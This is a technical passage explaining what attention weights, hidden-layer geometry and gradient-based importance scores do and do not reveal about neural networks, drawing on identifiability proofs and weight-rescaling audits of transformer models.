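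This test is weaker than it looks, because a random matrix almost always has full rank. Random sampling would miss low-rank alternatives even if there were many, and a rough count suggests there are. With 128 tokens and a head of width 64, the alternatives have 128 × 63 = 8,064 dimensions if we ignore the limit on rank. The attention matrices that satisfy the limit have 12,224 dimensions, and keeping every output fixed imposes 128 × 64 = 8,192 equations. This should leave 4,032 dimensions of alternatives, half as many as without the limit.

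The same count supports the idea about narrower keys. If the keys are at most half as wide as the values, there are more equations than free dimensions for inputs of any length, so we shouldn't expect a continuous family of alternatives. If we instead keep the keys fixed, each query has 64 adjustable numbers and must satisfy 64 equations, so any alternatives should be isolated points.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also built a version whose value vectors had 512 entries, as many as the token embeddings, and added the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. In principle, this makes the attention weights unique for inputs of up to 512 tokens. In the trained model, the value vectors were linearly independent only up to about 380 tokens, perhaps because words that occur together have related vectors. The change did not generally reduce accuracy on ten classification datasets.

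### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions when these proofs appeared. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks, which read text word by word, with an attention layer on top. In a negative film review, one network attended mainly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed other weights that favoured "was" and gave the same prediction, and argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction.

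They also compared each word's attention weight with its effect on the prediction, measured by gradients. On film reviews from IMDb, the rank correlation was about 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging.

Alternative attention weights that give the same output are unsurprising in a classifier with two possible answers, because the prediction depends on the weighted average only through a single number. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average, so fixing that number and the sum of the weights leaves 177 free dimensions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made a similar point in *Attention is not not Explanation*, their reply to Jain and Wallace. They also argued that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the model, because the component that computes them is learned together with it. Jain and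 Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the changed weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to use different attention weights but make the same predictions as the original. They succeeded, but the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They then used the weights to guide a simple network that processed each word separately. On IMDb, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights from the new models. This suggests that the original weights contained information about which words matter. But on hospital records of anaemia patients, the network scored 0.931 with the original weights and 0.932 with the adversarial ones.

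They also showed that attention was sometimes unnecessary. On a news dataset, giving every word equal attention lowered a model's score only from 0.964 to 0.960. It makes little sense to look for an explanation in learned attention weights that barely improve the score.

Alternative attention weights may be harder to find when the output contains more information. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same adversarial training did not produce different attention weights on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. This doesn't show that no alternatives exist.

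Two sets of attention weights with the same weighted average have the same efficient attention. Naim and Asher think this answers Jain and Wallace, but the alternative weights in that dispute only had to give the same prediction. Weights with different averages can lead to the same prediction, and their efficient attention then differs.

### What we learn by reading the weights directly

Anyone who can run the model can compute its attention weights directly, so there is no need to infer them from the output. Brunner and colleagues define identifiability relative to the head's output, so their result doesn't make a recorded attention weight uncertain.

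Interventions can also reveal the weights. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, if we raise the middle value to 1.5 and hold the attention weights fixed, the output rises from 1 to 1.2 with weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), but only to 1.1 with weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). An attention weight is how much the head's output changes per unit of change in that token's value. Effective and efficient attention are the same for both sets of weights, so we can't predict this difference from either. They describe what the output on one input depends on, but are unreliable for predicting what would happen if the values changed.

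We can't tell what a head is doing from its attention weights. Many heads direct most of their attention to one token, known as an attention sink. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), this happens because the weights must sum to one even when a head has little use for any token. The surplus goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. If a token's value vector is exactly zero, the token contributes nothing to the output whatever its attention weight, and its effective attention is zero.

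Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, showed that sinks can also change a head's output. They studied vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. In one large model, some sinks had values less than a fifth of the usual size, so the heads that attended to them added almost nothing. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had values of ordinary size and sent nearly the same vector to every position. The two kinds have similar attention maps, so one has to examine the values to tell them apart. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where a sink with a large value can dominate a head's output.

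A sink with a value near zero can still matter, because it takes attention away from other tokens. With weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), our example outputs 0.15. If we prevent the head from attending to the first token, the other two get 0.5 each and the output is 1.5. The first token reduces the output tenfold, although its effective attention is zero. Fesser and colleagues found that setting the value of a near-zero sink to exactly zero had little effect on the model's final representations, but removing the attention to it disrupted them. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) also concludes that a small value does not make a sink redundant.

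Describing attention as going from one word to another can also be misleading, because each layer mixes information between positions, so later layers attend to mixtures. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much the original token contributes to the vector at its position in BERT. The median contribution was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. A linear map could still recover 93% of the tokens from the last layer, but a large attention weight on a position is not the same as a large influence from its original word.

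### Long contexts

The number of alternatives grows with the length of the input, while heads stay about the same width. A head of width 128 that reads 128,000 tokens has at least 127,871 free dimensions in its attention weights. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (Joshi, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for models with inputs this long. A head would need to be about a million entries wide to preserve every difference between attention patterns over a million tokens.

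They use this to argue that long-context models don't need to attend to every token. Carathéodory's theorem gives a sharper result, that any weighted average of vectors with 128 entries is also a weighted average of at most 129 of them. Some choice of 129 tokens, suitably weighted, would therefore reproduce the head's output exactly, even if its attention is spread over all 128,000. But which tokens work depends on their value vectors, and they may not be the ones with the largest attention weights.

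Joshi, Dixit and colleagues tested 20 language models while keeping only the tokens with the largest attention weights. Keeping one token in 50 lowered the scores of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B by at most two points on tests of retrieval, mathematics and programming. The much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped from 60 to 38 on a retrieval test. A method that chooses tokens partly at random almost eliminated this loss, so the small model did not need its full attention pattern either. The experiments measured test scores, and the heads' outputs may well have changed.

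Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, give an exact formula for that change. If a head drops some tokens and rescales the remaining attention weights to sum to one, the error in its output is

(share of attention dropped) × (average of the kept values − average of the dropped values),

where both averages use the attention weights. With weights of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) on the values 0, 1 and 2, we can drop the first and last tokens, which have 60% of the attention, without any error. The dropped values average 1, which is also the value of the middle token. If we keep only the first token instead, the output falls from 1 to 0.

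An attention map with a few bright spots can also mislead readers about how much attention the other tokens receive. Yang and Li calculate that if the scores follow a standard normal distribution, only a few tokens stand out in a long text, but it takes about 61% of the tokens to account for 90% of the attention.

Attention weights can still help identify which parts of a long text influenced an answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that averaging the weights over all heads is unreliable. They instead removed parts of the text, observed how the model's output changed, and used the results to learn how much to rely on each head. Their estimates were about as good as those from methods that need many removals for every new answer. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) first identifies the circuit for answering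 with a passage copied from the text, then reports strong results from a single head in that circuit.

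## Proofs about what outputs fix in hidden vectors

Many claims about what a language model represents are about its hidden vectors, for example that two texts have similar vectors or that some direction stands for French. Researchers have proved how much a model's outputs determine about the last hidden vector before the logits. There is no comparable theorem for earlier layers, and the clearest results concern much simpler networks.

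### The last hidden layer

Let f(x) be the last hidden vector for a text x, after the final normalisation step, and let g(y) be the output vector of a token y, which is its row of the unembedding matrix. The logit of y is the dot product f(x)·g(y). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every f(x) with A·f(x) and every g(y) with (A⁻¹)ᵀ·g(y) leaves the logits unchanged because A cancels, just as M cancels between the queries and keys of an attention head.

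In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that if two models with hidden vectors of the same width give the same probabilities on every text, then, under a mild condition, a single invertible matrix turns all the last hidden vectors of one model into those of the other. The models' earlier layers can still be quite different.

The proof uses the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens a and b, which equals f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) because the softmax denominator cancels. Two models with the same outputs must agree on every such log ratio. If the hidden vectors have D entries, we pick D pairs of tokens whose difference vectors g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent in both models. This gives D linear equations for each model's hidden vector, with the same log ratios in both sets of equations. Solving them expresses one model's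 hidden vector as a matrix times the other's, with the same matrix for every input x.

Roeder and colleagues call the need for enough independent differences the diversity condition. It requires at least D + 1 tokens, which language models easily have. GPT-2 small's hidden vectors have 768 entries, so it needs at least 769 tokens, and it has about 50,000.

The D log ratios equal an invertible matrix times the last hidden vector, f(x). Someone who sees only the probabilities can therefore compute a vector that carries the same information as f(x), in different coordinates.

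### Angles change and parallels do not

Some common measurements depend heavily on the choice of coordinates. Suppose two texts have the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), two tokens have the output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1).

| | Original model | Rewritten model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector of the first text | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden vector of the second text | (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
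| Output vector of the first token | (1, 0) | (1, −10) |
| Output vector of the second token | (0, 1) | (0, 10) |
| Logits for the first text | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Logits for the second text | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Cosine similarity of the two texts | 0 | 0.995 |
| Cosine similarity of the two tokens | 0 | −0.995 |

The two texts appear unrelated by cosine similarity in the original model and almost identical in the rewritten one. The two tokens go from appearing unrelated to appearing nearly opposite.

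A real transformer with RMSNorm can't apply an arbitrary invertible matrix after its final normalisation, but it can reproduce the matrix's effect on angles and lengths. Any invertible matrix amounts to a rotation, then a separate stretch of each entry, then another rotation (where rotations may include reflections). Rotating the residual stream supplies the first rotation, and the learned factors of the final RMSNorm supply the stretches, which are about 1.42 and 0.07 in this example. The model can't supply the last rotation, but that rotation wouldn't change angles or lengths. This construction requires an unembedding matrix that is separate from the embedding table. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so changing that matrix to compensate at the output would also change the input.

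*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. The table lists some of them.

| Measurement | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Number of dimensions the vectors span | any invertible matrix |
| Canonical correlation (how closely the best linear maps can match two sets of vectors) | any invertible matrix |
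| Cosine similarity | rotation and uniform rescaling |
| Nearest neighbours | rotation and uniform rescaling |
| Share of variance in the leading principal components | rotation and uniform rescaling |
| Lengths and distances | rotation only |

Multiplying hidden vectors by any invertible matrix A also preserves parallel differences: if the step from one hidden vector to another is parallel to the step between two others, the two steps stay parallel in the rewritten model. It also preserves linear decodability, the property that some weighted sum of a hidden vector's entries predicts a fact about the text. If a probe (the vector of those weights) is w in the original model, then (A⁻¹)ᵀ·w gives the same predictions in the rewritten one.

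In practice, a researcher may still find the probe in one model and miss it in the other. In the example, the probe (0, 1) reads off the second coordinate of the original vectors. In the rewritten model it becomes (0, 10), and its squared length is 100 times as large. Most training procedures for probes penalise squared length, and Yao and colleagues point out that such a penalty leaves invariance only to rotations and reflections.

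The proofs also give a reason not to treat probes and steering vectors as the same kind of object. A steering vector is added to a hidden vector, so it changes as hidden vectors do. If the steering vector and the probe are both (0, 1) in the original model, then after the change of coordinates the steering vector is (1, 0.1) and the probe is (0, 10). Their cosine similarity drops from 1 to about 0.1, although adding the steering vector still raises the probe's reading by exactly 1. Researchers often compare the two by cosine similarity, but the result depends on the coordinates of the particular network.

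The same problem can affect KeyDiff, a method that saves memory on long texts by using the cosine similarity between an attention head's keys to decide which tokens to drop from storage. Queries and keys can be transformed together in ways that leave the head's output unchanged but change these similarities, even with rotary position encoding. Yao and colleagues note that KeyDiff could therefore drop different tokens in two models that compute the same function. The method can still be effective, but this weakens explanations of its success that rely on the geometry of the keys.

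Yao and colleagues accept the reply that training produces one particular network, whose angles are a fact about it. They argue that these angles describe those particular weights, and that a researcher who wants to generalise has to show that the angles stay the same when the model is retrained.

### Linear properties that hold in all or none

The diversity condition fails if the model leaves some direction unused. Suppose hidden vectors have three entries but the third entry of every output vector is zero. The third entry of a hidden vector then has no effect on the logits, so it can be any function of the text, even a complicated nonlinear one. If two models differ in this way, no single matrix relates their hidden vectors.

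*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that doesn't require the diversity condition and also covers models of different widths. Two models give the same probabilities on every text exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their hidden vectors that affect the probabilities, and a compensating map relates the corresponding parts of their output vectors. These parts have the same number of dimensions in both models. This number equals the rank of a table of log probability ratios with one row per text and one column per token, so the outputs determine it. A model with 4,096 entries in its hidden vectors can match one with 768 only if at most 768 of its dimensions affect the probabilities.

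Marconato and colleagues used this to study why so many language models appear to represent things linearly. Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text s. A model represents this question linearly if there are a fixed matrix B and a fixed vector b such that, for every text s,

f(s + question) = B·f(s) + b.

They only require this in the directions that matter for the answer tokens. The log odds of "yes" against "no" after the question are then

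(g(yes) − g(no))·(B·f(s) + b),

which is a weighted sum of the entries of f(s) plus a constant. A linear probe on the hidden vector of the text alone can therefore predict how the model would answer the question.

If we multiply all hidden vectors by A, the same relation holds with A·B·A⁻¹ in place of B and A·b in place of b. So if one model has the property, every model with the same outputs has it too. Without the diversity condition, this result also requires the relation to involve only the parts of the vectors that affect the probabilities.

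The theorem concerns the model's own answers, so a probe of this kind predicts whether the model would answer "yes", regardless of whether "yes" is correct. The theorem applies equally to meaningless strings and to questions about English. It explains why a linear property found in one model would appear in equivalent models, but not why any model has linear properties.

Marconato and colleagues show that parallel differences between output vectors correspond to a pattern in the model's probabilities. For example, in the directions that affect the outputs, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log odds within one pair are a fixed multiple of the log odds within the other on every text. One can check this using only the model's output probabilities. The condition is strict, and real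 models presumably meet it only roughly.

Outside those directions, parallel steps may not stay parallel even if the outputs stay the same. If the third entry of every hidden vector is zero, the parallel steps (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) between output vectors could become (1, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −3) without changing any logit. Large distortions of this kind would dominate a plot of the leading principal components. Yet researchers regularly see parallel steps in such plots, which suggests that the distortions are small in trained models. Marconato and colleagues suggest that designers may choose widths for which the diversity condition happens to hold, or that the architecture and training procedure may bias models toward less distorted solutions.

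### Choosing a geometry

Since the outputs do not determine angles, researchers who want to use angles need another reason to choose one way of measuring them. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed basing the choice on the meanings of words. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product replaces the ordinary dot product with one that makes the directions of any two separable concepts perpendicular.

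Testing enough pairs of concepts to find such an inner product would be impractical, so Park and colleagues rely on a statistical assumption. If we draw a word at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, this tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption leads them to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ·Σ⁻¹·v,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, with every token counted equally. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent recipe known as whitening. One first transforms the output vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, without correlations, and then uses the ordinary dot product.

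This inner product solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates. When a change of coordinates alters the output vectors, Σ changes too, and the two effects cancel. Suppose the vocabulary in the example has four tokens, with output vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first and third are perpendicular under the causal inner product both before and after the rewrite, although their ordinary cosine similarity goes from 0 to −0.995.

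For hidden vectors, the matching formula is f(x)ᵀ·Σ·f(x′). This multiplies out to the covariance between the logits for x and the logits for x′ across the vocabulary, so anyone who has the logits can compute it. Two texts are similar by this measure if the model raises and lowers the logits of the same tokens after both.

The formula still depends on choices that the outputs don't determine. Weighting tokens by their frequency in ordinary text would give a different Σ and different angles, which would be just as independent of the coordinates. Park and colleagues weight tokens equally because separable concepts may be correlated in real text. Requiring concept directions to be perpendicular also doesn't fully determine the inner product. In D dimensions an inner product has D(D + 1)/2 adjustable numbers, and making D concept directions perpendicular to one another imposes only D(D − 1)/2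 conditions, which leaves D numbers free. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) accordingly presents the covariance formula as one concrete example of a causal inner product.

Park and colleagues tested the formula on Meta's LLaMA-2 and report that it reflects the structure of meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the strength of such evidence, because the perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. The objection is serious because two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the width of the smallest LLaMA-2 model, typically have a cosine similarity of magnitude about 0.016. We would therefore expect concepts to be nearly perpendicular even if the formula had nothing to do with meaning. A better test is whether related concepts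 fail to be perpendicular.

Part of the proposal doesn't depend on geometry. A steering vector for French should raise the odds of "roi" against "king" and leave the odds of "king" against "queen" unchanged. These conditions depend only on dot products between a change in the hidden vector and differences of output vectors. These dot products are the same in every equivalent model, so a steering vector that satisfies the conditions in one model has an exact counterpart in all the others.

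### Models that match only approximately

The theorems so far assume that two models give exactly the same probabilities on every text, which separately trained models never do. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can give nearly equal probabilities without their hidden vectors being nearly linearly related. The paper measures closeness by KL divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training a language model amounts to reducing this quantity.

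In their counterexample, one model's hidden vectors form a cluster for each token, close to the direction of that token's output vector. A second model has the same clusters in a different order, so each cluster has new neighbours and no matrix can turn one arrangement into the other. When the output vectors are short, neighbouring tokens get some of the probability, so the two models' predictions differ. As the output vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same token and their probabilities become nearly identical. When the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between their hidden vectors, which would be 1 for an exact linear relation, stayed at or below 0.001.

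Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers with two-dimensional hidden vectors. Two training runs had almost the same test loss, but trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The KL divergence between these classifiers was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close despite the similar loss.

KL divergence is a weak measure here because it gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, the token's logits differ by almost 14 relative to the likely tokens, but this adds only about 0.00001 to the divergence. The proof of linear identifiability uses log ratios, which can involve any token, however unlikely.

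*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restores the result by using a stricter comparison. It proves that if two models' logits are close after subtracting the average logit for each text, their last hidden vectors must be close to linearly related. The guarantee is weaker if the logits barely vary along some of the hidden dimensions. The paper also bounds the squared logit distance by the KL divergence times 4(log τ)²/τ, where τ is the smallest probability that either model ever gives a token. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 would therefore guarantee, at best, that the squared distance is below about 2,300.

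This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students on an image dataset to minimise KL divergence and others to match the teacher's logits. Concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher were largely unreadable in the KL-trained students, but the logit-trained students preserved them much better. So the all-or-none theorem does not carry over to models that are only close in KL divergence, since one can have a linear property that the other lacks.

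Trained language models may not reach the worst case. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that their last layers were closer to being linear transformations of one another than three earlier layers were. Marconato and colleagues list further gaps between theory and practice. Their theorem requires the models to share a vocabulary, and the argument that well-trained models must be equivalent assumes that each can represent the true distribution of text exactly. Softmax never gives a probability of zero, so these models cannot exactly represent a distribution in which some sequences never occur.

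### The middle of a linear network

Between a middle layer and the logits there are further nonlinear layers, and a change in one can compensate for a change in another. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, solved it completely for a network simple enough to analyse, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function:

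output = W₂·W₁·x.

The hidden vector is h = W₁·x. The analysis covers every choice of weights that reaches the lowest possible squared error on the training data, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output. It doesn't depend on how the network got its weights.

They compared hidden layers by their similarity matrices, which contain the dot product of the hidden vectors for each pair of training inputs. Rotating a hidden layer doesn't change its matrix. Neuroscientists use such matrices to compare brains with artificial networks because this doesn't require matching individual neurons. The solutions fall into four nested or overlapping classes, whose definitions use "size" to mean the sum of squared entries.

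| Class | What the weights minimise besides the training error | Hidden vectors on the training data | Unique similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary | no |
| Least-squares | size of W₂·W₁ | almost arbitrary | no |
| Minimum representation-norm | size of the hidden vectors plus size of W₂ | unique up to rotation | yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | unique up to rotation | yes |

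A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows the difference. Suppose the only training example is an input of 2 with a target of 12, so the two weights must multiply to 6. In the first two classes, the hidden activation can be any number except zero. Minimising the representation norm gives the activation and the outgoing weight the same size, √12 (about 3.46), so the single entry of the similarity matrix is 12. Minimising the weight norm gives both weights size √6, so the activation is about 4.90 in size and the entry is 24. The network computes the same function in every case, but the two stricter rules each fix the entry at a different value.

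To illustrate the freedom in the first two classes, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden units to output the position of each of 16 items in a hierarchy of living things and objects. Each item had a random input vector. They found weights that solved the task and made the 16 × 16 table of hidden activations look like an elephant when plotted as an image. This is possible because the random inputs are linearly independent, so W₁ can map them to almost any hidden vectors, and W₂ can then produce the right outputs as long as the hidden vectors retain enough information.

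The elephant network's similarity matrix had a clear structure, but one unrelated to the hierarchy. With minimum representation-norm weights, the activations looked random, yet items close together in the hierarchy had similar hidden vectors. With minimum weight-norm weights, the similarity matrix reflected both the hierarchy and the input vectors.

Linear decodability is also less secure here than in the last layer of a language model, because the outputs guarantee only that the hidden layer contains the information needed to compute them. In the first two classes, W₁ can pass on information about the input that the task does not need, and W₂ can remove it. Another network with the same function may discard that information in its first layer, so a probe for it would succeed in one network and fail in the other.

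Even when information is always present in the hidden layer, the probe needed to read it can change. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to the hidden layer, then moved the networks randomly among solutions to the task without refitting the decoder. The decoder soon failed, although the networks still solved the task. Braun and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden vectors from another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended more on which classes the two networks belonged to than on whether they computed the same function.

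### Why weight noise matters and input noise does not

Trained networks, and brains, often have hidden layers that do reflect the task. Braun and colleagues asked what could favour such solutions. Good performance on new data can't, because the error on any dataset depends only on the function the network computes. Noise added to the input can't either, because the error it is expected to add is proportional to the size of W₂·W₁, which is the function itself. Input noise therefore favours the least-squares class, in which the hidden vectors are almost arbitrary.

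Noise in the weights is different because it acts inside the network. Noise in W₂ causes an output error proportional to the hidden vector, so large activations increase the error. Noise in W₁ passes through W₂, so large outgoing weights increase the error it causes. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is the size of the hidden vectors plus the size of W₂, apart from a constant and an overall factor, and minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this same sum.

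In the network with one hidden unit, the best solution has a cost of 12 + 12 = 24. Making the activation ten times larger and the outgoing weight ten times smaller raises the cost to 1,200 + 0.12, about 50 times as much. Changing how much noise each layer receives would shift the balance between the two terms, but in the general case this only multiplies the whole similarity matrix by a constant, so the pattern of similarities stays the same.

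Requiring robustness to weight noise thus singles out one geometry, up to rotation, but the outputs do not impose this requirement. If two networks have similar hidden layers, a shared robustness requirement may explain the similarity better than the function they share.

### Elephants in a nonlinear network

Braun and colleagues also ran simulations with ReLU networks, for which nobody has a complete description of the solutions. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights. Its similarity matrix followed the ten digit classes. They then adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image. This requirement is weaker than keeping the function the same, since the probabilities and the predictions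 on new images could change.

They therefore also used changes that keep the outputs exactly the same, such as rescaling neurons, duplicating them and adding neurons with outgoing weights of zero. These changes were enough to produce a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the digits. They also altered the incoming weights only in directions that never occur in the training images, for example at pixels that are always blank. This keeps the outputs the same on the training data but not on every possible input.

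The networks responded to noise much as the linear theory predicts:

| Change to the trained network | With noise in the input | With noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled neurons | no extra errors | more errors |
| Added neurons without effect | no extra errors | more errors |
| Duplicated neurons | no extra errors | somewhat more errors |
| Altered weights for unused input directions | more errors | no extra errors |

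Without noise, all the networks had about the same test error. With noise, the networks with duplicated neurons did better than the other expanded networks because the noise in the copies partly averages out. In the last row, input noise made the altered weights affect the output because it added nonzero values along directions that had always been zero.

These results show which hidden layers are possible for a given function, but training may reach only a small part of that range. Gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights, especially when it starts from small weights, as it did for the digit network. Braun and colleagues found the elephants only by searching for them.

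## Rewriting a trained model without changing its outputs

Researchers can use a network's symmetries to test an interpretability method. They apply an exact symmetry to a trained model's weights, check that the outputs are numerically the same, and repeat the measurement. If the result changes, the measurement depends on the particular weights as well as the function they compute.

### Gradients as a measure of importance

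*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) applied this design to gradients. The gradient of the loss (the error that training reduces) with respect to a weight is how much the loss changes per unit change in that weight. Some tools treat a large gradient as a sign that a component matters, for example when choosing which attention heads to remove to make a model smaller.

In the earlier two-neuron network, the first neuron contributes 3·ReLU(2x) in one version and 0.6·ReLU(10x) in the other. At x = 1, the gradients of the output with respect to the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are 3 and 2 in the first version, and 0.6 and 10 in the second. Their combined size is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, in the first version and about 10 in the second. By this measure, the neuron looks almost three times as important in the second version, although both versions compute the same function.

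The same happens in an attention head. If we multiply its query matrix by c and its key matrix by 1/c, the attention scores stay the same, but the query gradient is multiplied by 1/c and the key gradient by c. The value and output matrices behave the same way.

### Why any ranking is possible

Let a and b be the squared sizes of a head's query and key gradients. After the rescaling, the head's combined gradient size S satisfies

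S² = a/c² + b·c².

The right-hand side is never less than 2√(ab), and it grows without limit as c approaches zero or infinity. So we can give the head any score above this minimum by choosing c. To produce a chosen ranking, we give the heads scores in that order, all above the largest of their minimums. Each head has its own c, so we can set each score independently.

For example, suppose one head has query and key gradients of size 3 and 4, and another has two gradients of size 1. Their scores are 5 and about 1.4. Rescaling the second head with c = 6 changes its gradients to 1/6 and 6, so its score rises to about 6 and it ranks first.

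The theorem requires both gradients to be nonzero. When query heads share one set of keys, the theorem applies to the groups of heads, not to the heads within them.

Kim tried the construction on one layer of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and reversed the ranking of all 12 heads. The scales ranged from 0.159 to 4.53. No logit changed by more than 0.000008, and no prediction changed.

### Results on trained models

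The main experiment consists of 66 audits of language models trained on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Each audit rescaled the heads of one layer by factors between 0.125 and 10. Kim compared gradients only after checking that the predictions had stayed the same. In the median audit, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients before the rewrite was still in the top three afterward. These layers have 12 heads, and two random choices of three heads would also have a median of one head in common. Audits of an image classifier and two sizes of GPT-2 gave the same median.

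Another 14 audits ranked all the heads in a model together and removed the lowest 15%. The largest effect was in ELECTRA, a relative of BERT that classified film reviews with 95.18% accuracy before pruning. The original and rewritten versions made identical predictions on the 128 reviews used for the check. Pruning by gradient then removed 22 of the 144 heads from each version, 18 of which were the same in both. The pruned models had accuracies of 50.92% and 94.84%.

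The bad result came from the published weights, where pruning based on gradients removed every head in the last layer. In the rewritten model, it kept two of them. The badly pruned model scored 50.92% on these reviews, the same as an untrained classifier in another of Kim's experiments, so it was probably giving nearly every review the same answer. The rewrite wasn't designed to improve pruning, and a different rewrite could have reversed the outcome.

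Milder rewrites also changed which heads were selected, but the effect on accuracy varied by task. The table shows results for RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, after rescaling value and output matrices by factors between 0.5 and 2. Overlap is the number of heads selected in both versions divided by the number selected in either.

| Task | Heads removed | Overlap | Accuracy gap (percentage points) |
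|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | lowest 15% | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | highest 15% | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | lowest 15% | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | highest 15% | 0.42 | 18.5 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | lowest 15% | 0.63 | 17.9 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | highest 15% | 0.33 | 7.4 |

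These findings concern the raw size of weight gradients. Some common pruning methods instead score a head by the gradient with respect to a switch on its output, or by its activations multiplied by their gradients. Rescaling the head's matrices doesn't change either score.

Published models are already somewhat unbalanced. In the eight that Kim measured, making the two matrices of each pair equal in size would take scales between 0.837 and 1.077. This is a much smaller change than even the mild rewrites make, so the audits don't show that natural imbalance often changes which heads get pruned. In one test, RoBERTa's accuracy after four rounds of pruning was 89.22% when the pruning was based on the published weights and 88.24% when Kim balanced the weights first.

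### Tools that rewrite models routinely

Engineers often apply exact rewrites when they compress models. Quantisation stores numbers at low precision, for example as 8-bit integers, and works badly when a few numbers are much larger than the rest. Kim describes tools that even out the weights of neighbouring layers or move scale from activations into weights before quantising. Another tool rotates a transformer's internal vectors before deleting some of their entries. The results of a gradient-based method applied afterwards depend on a rewrite chosen for an unrelated reason.

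Shashank (2026), in *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)*, rotated the residual stream of t5-small, a translation model with 60 million weights. A few entries of the stream had been so large that 8-bit quantisation left too little precision for the others. The rotation spread these large values over many entries without changing the function the model computes. It improved the signal-to-noise ratio after quantisation by about 11 decibels, which is roughly a 13-fold reduction in relative noise power. A model's function therefore doesn't determine whether its residual stream has a few oversized entries.

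### Scores that stay the same

The gradient of an output with respect to the input depends only on the function, so no exact rewrite can change it. Removing a whole head has the same effect in both versions because the rewrite doesn't change the head's contribution to the residual stream. In all 66 audits, the three heads whose removal changed the logits most were the same before and after the rewrite.

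Multiplying each weight by its gradient cancels the rescaling. In the two-neuron network, the product for the first neuron's incoming weight is 6 in both versions (2 × 3 and 10 × 0.6). Kim scores attention heads similarly, multiplying the size of each matrix by the size of its gradient. Another remedy is to balance the two matrices before computing gradients. In the two-neuron network, this gives weights of √6, as minimising the sum of squares does.

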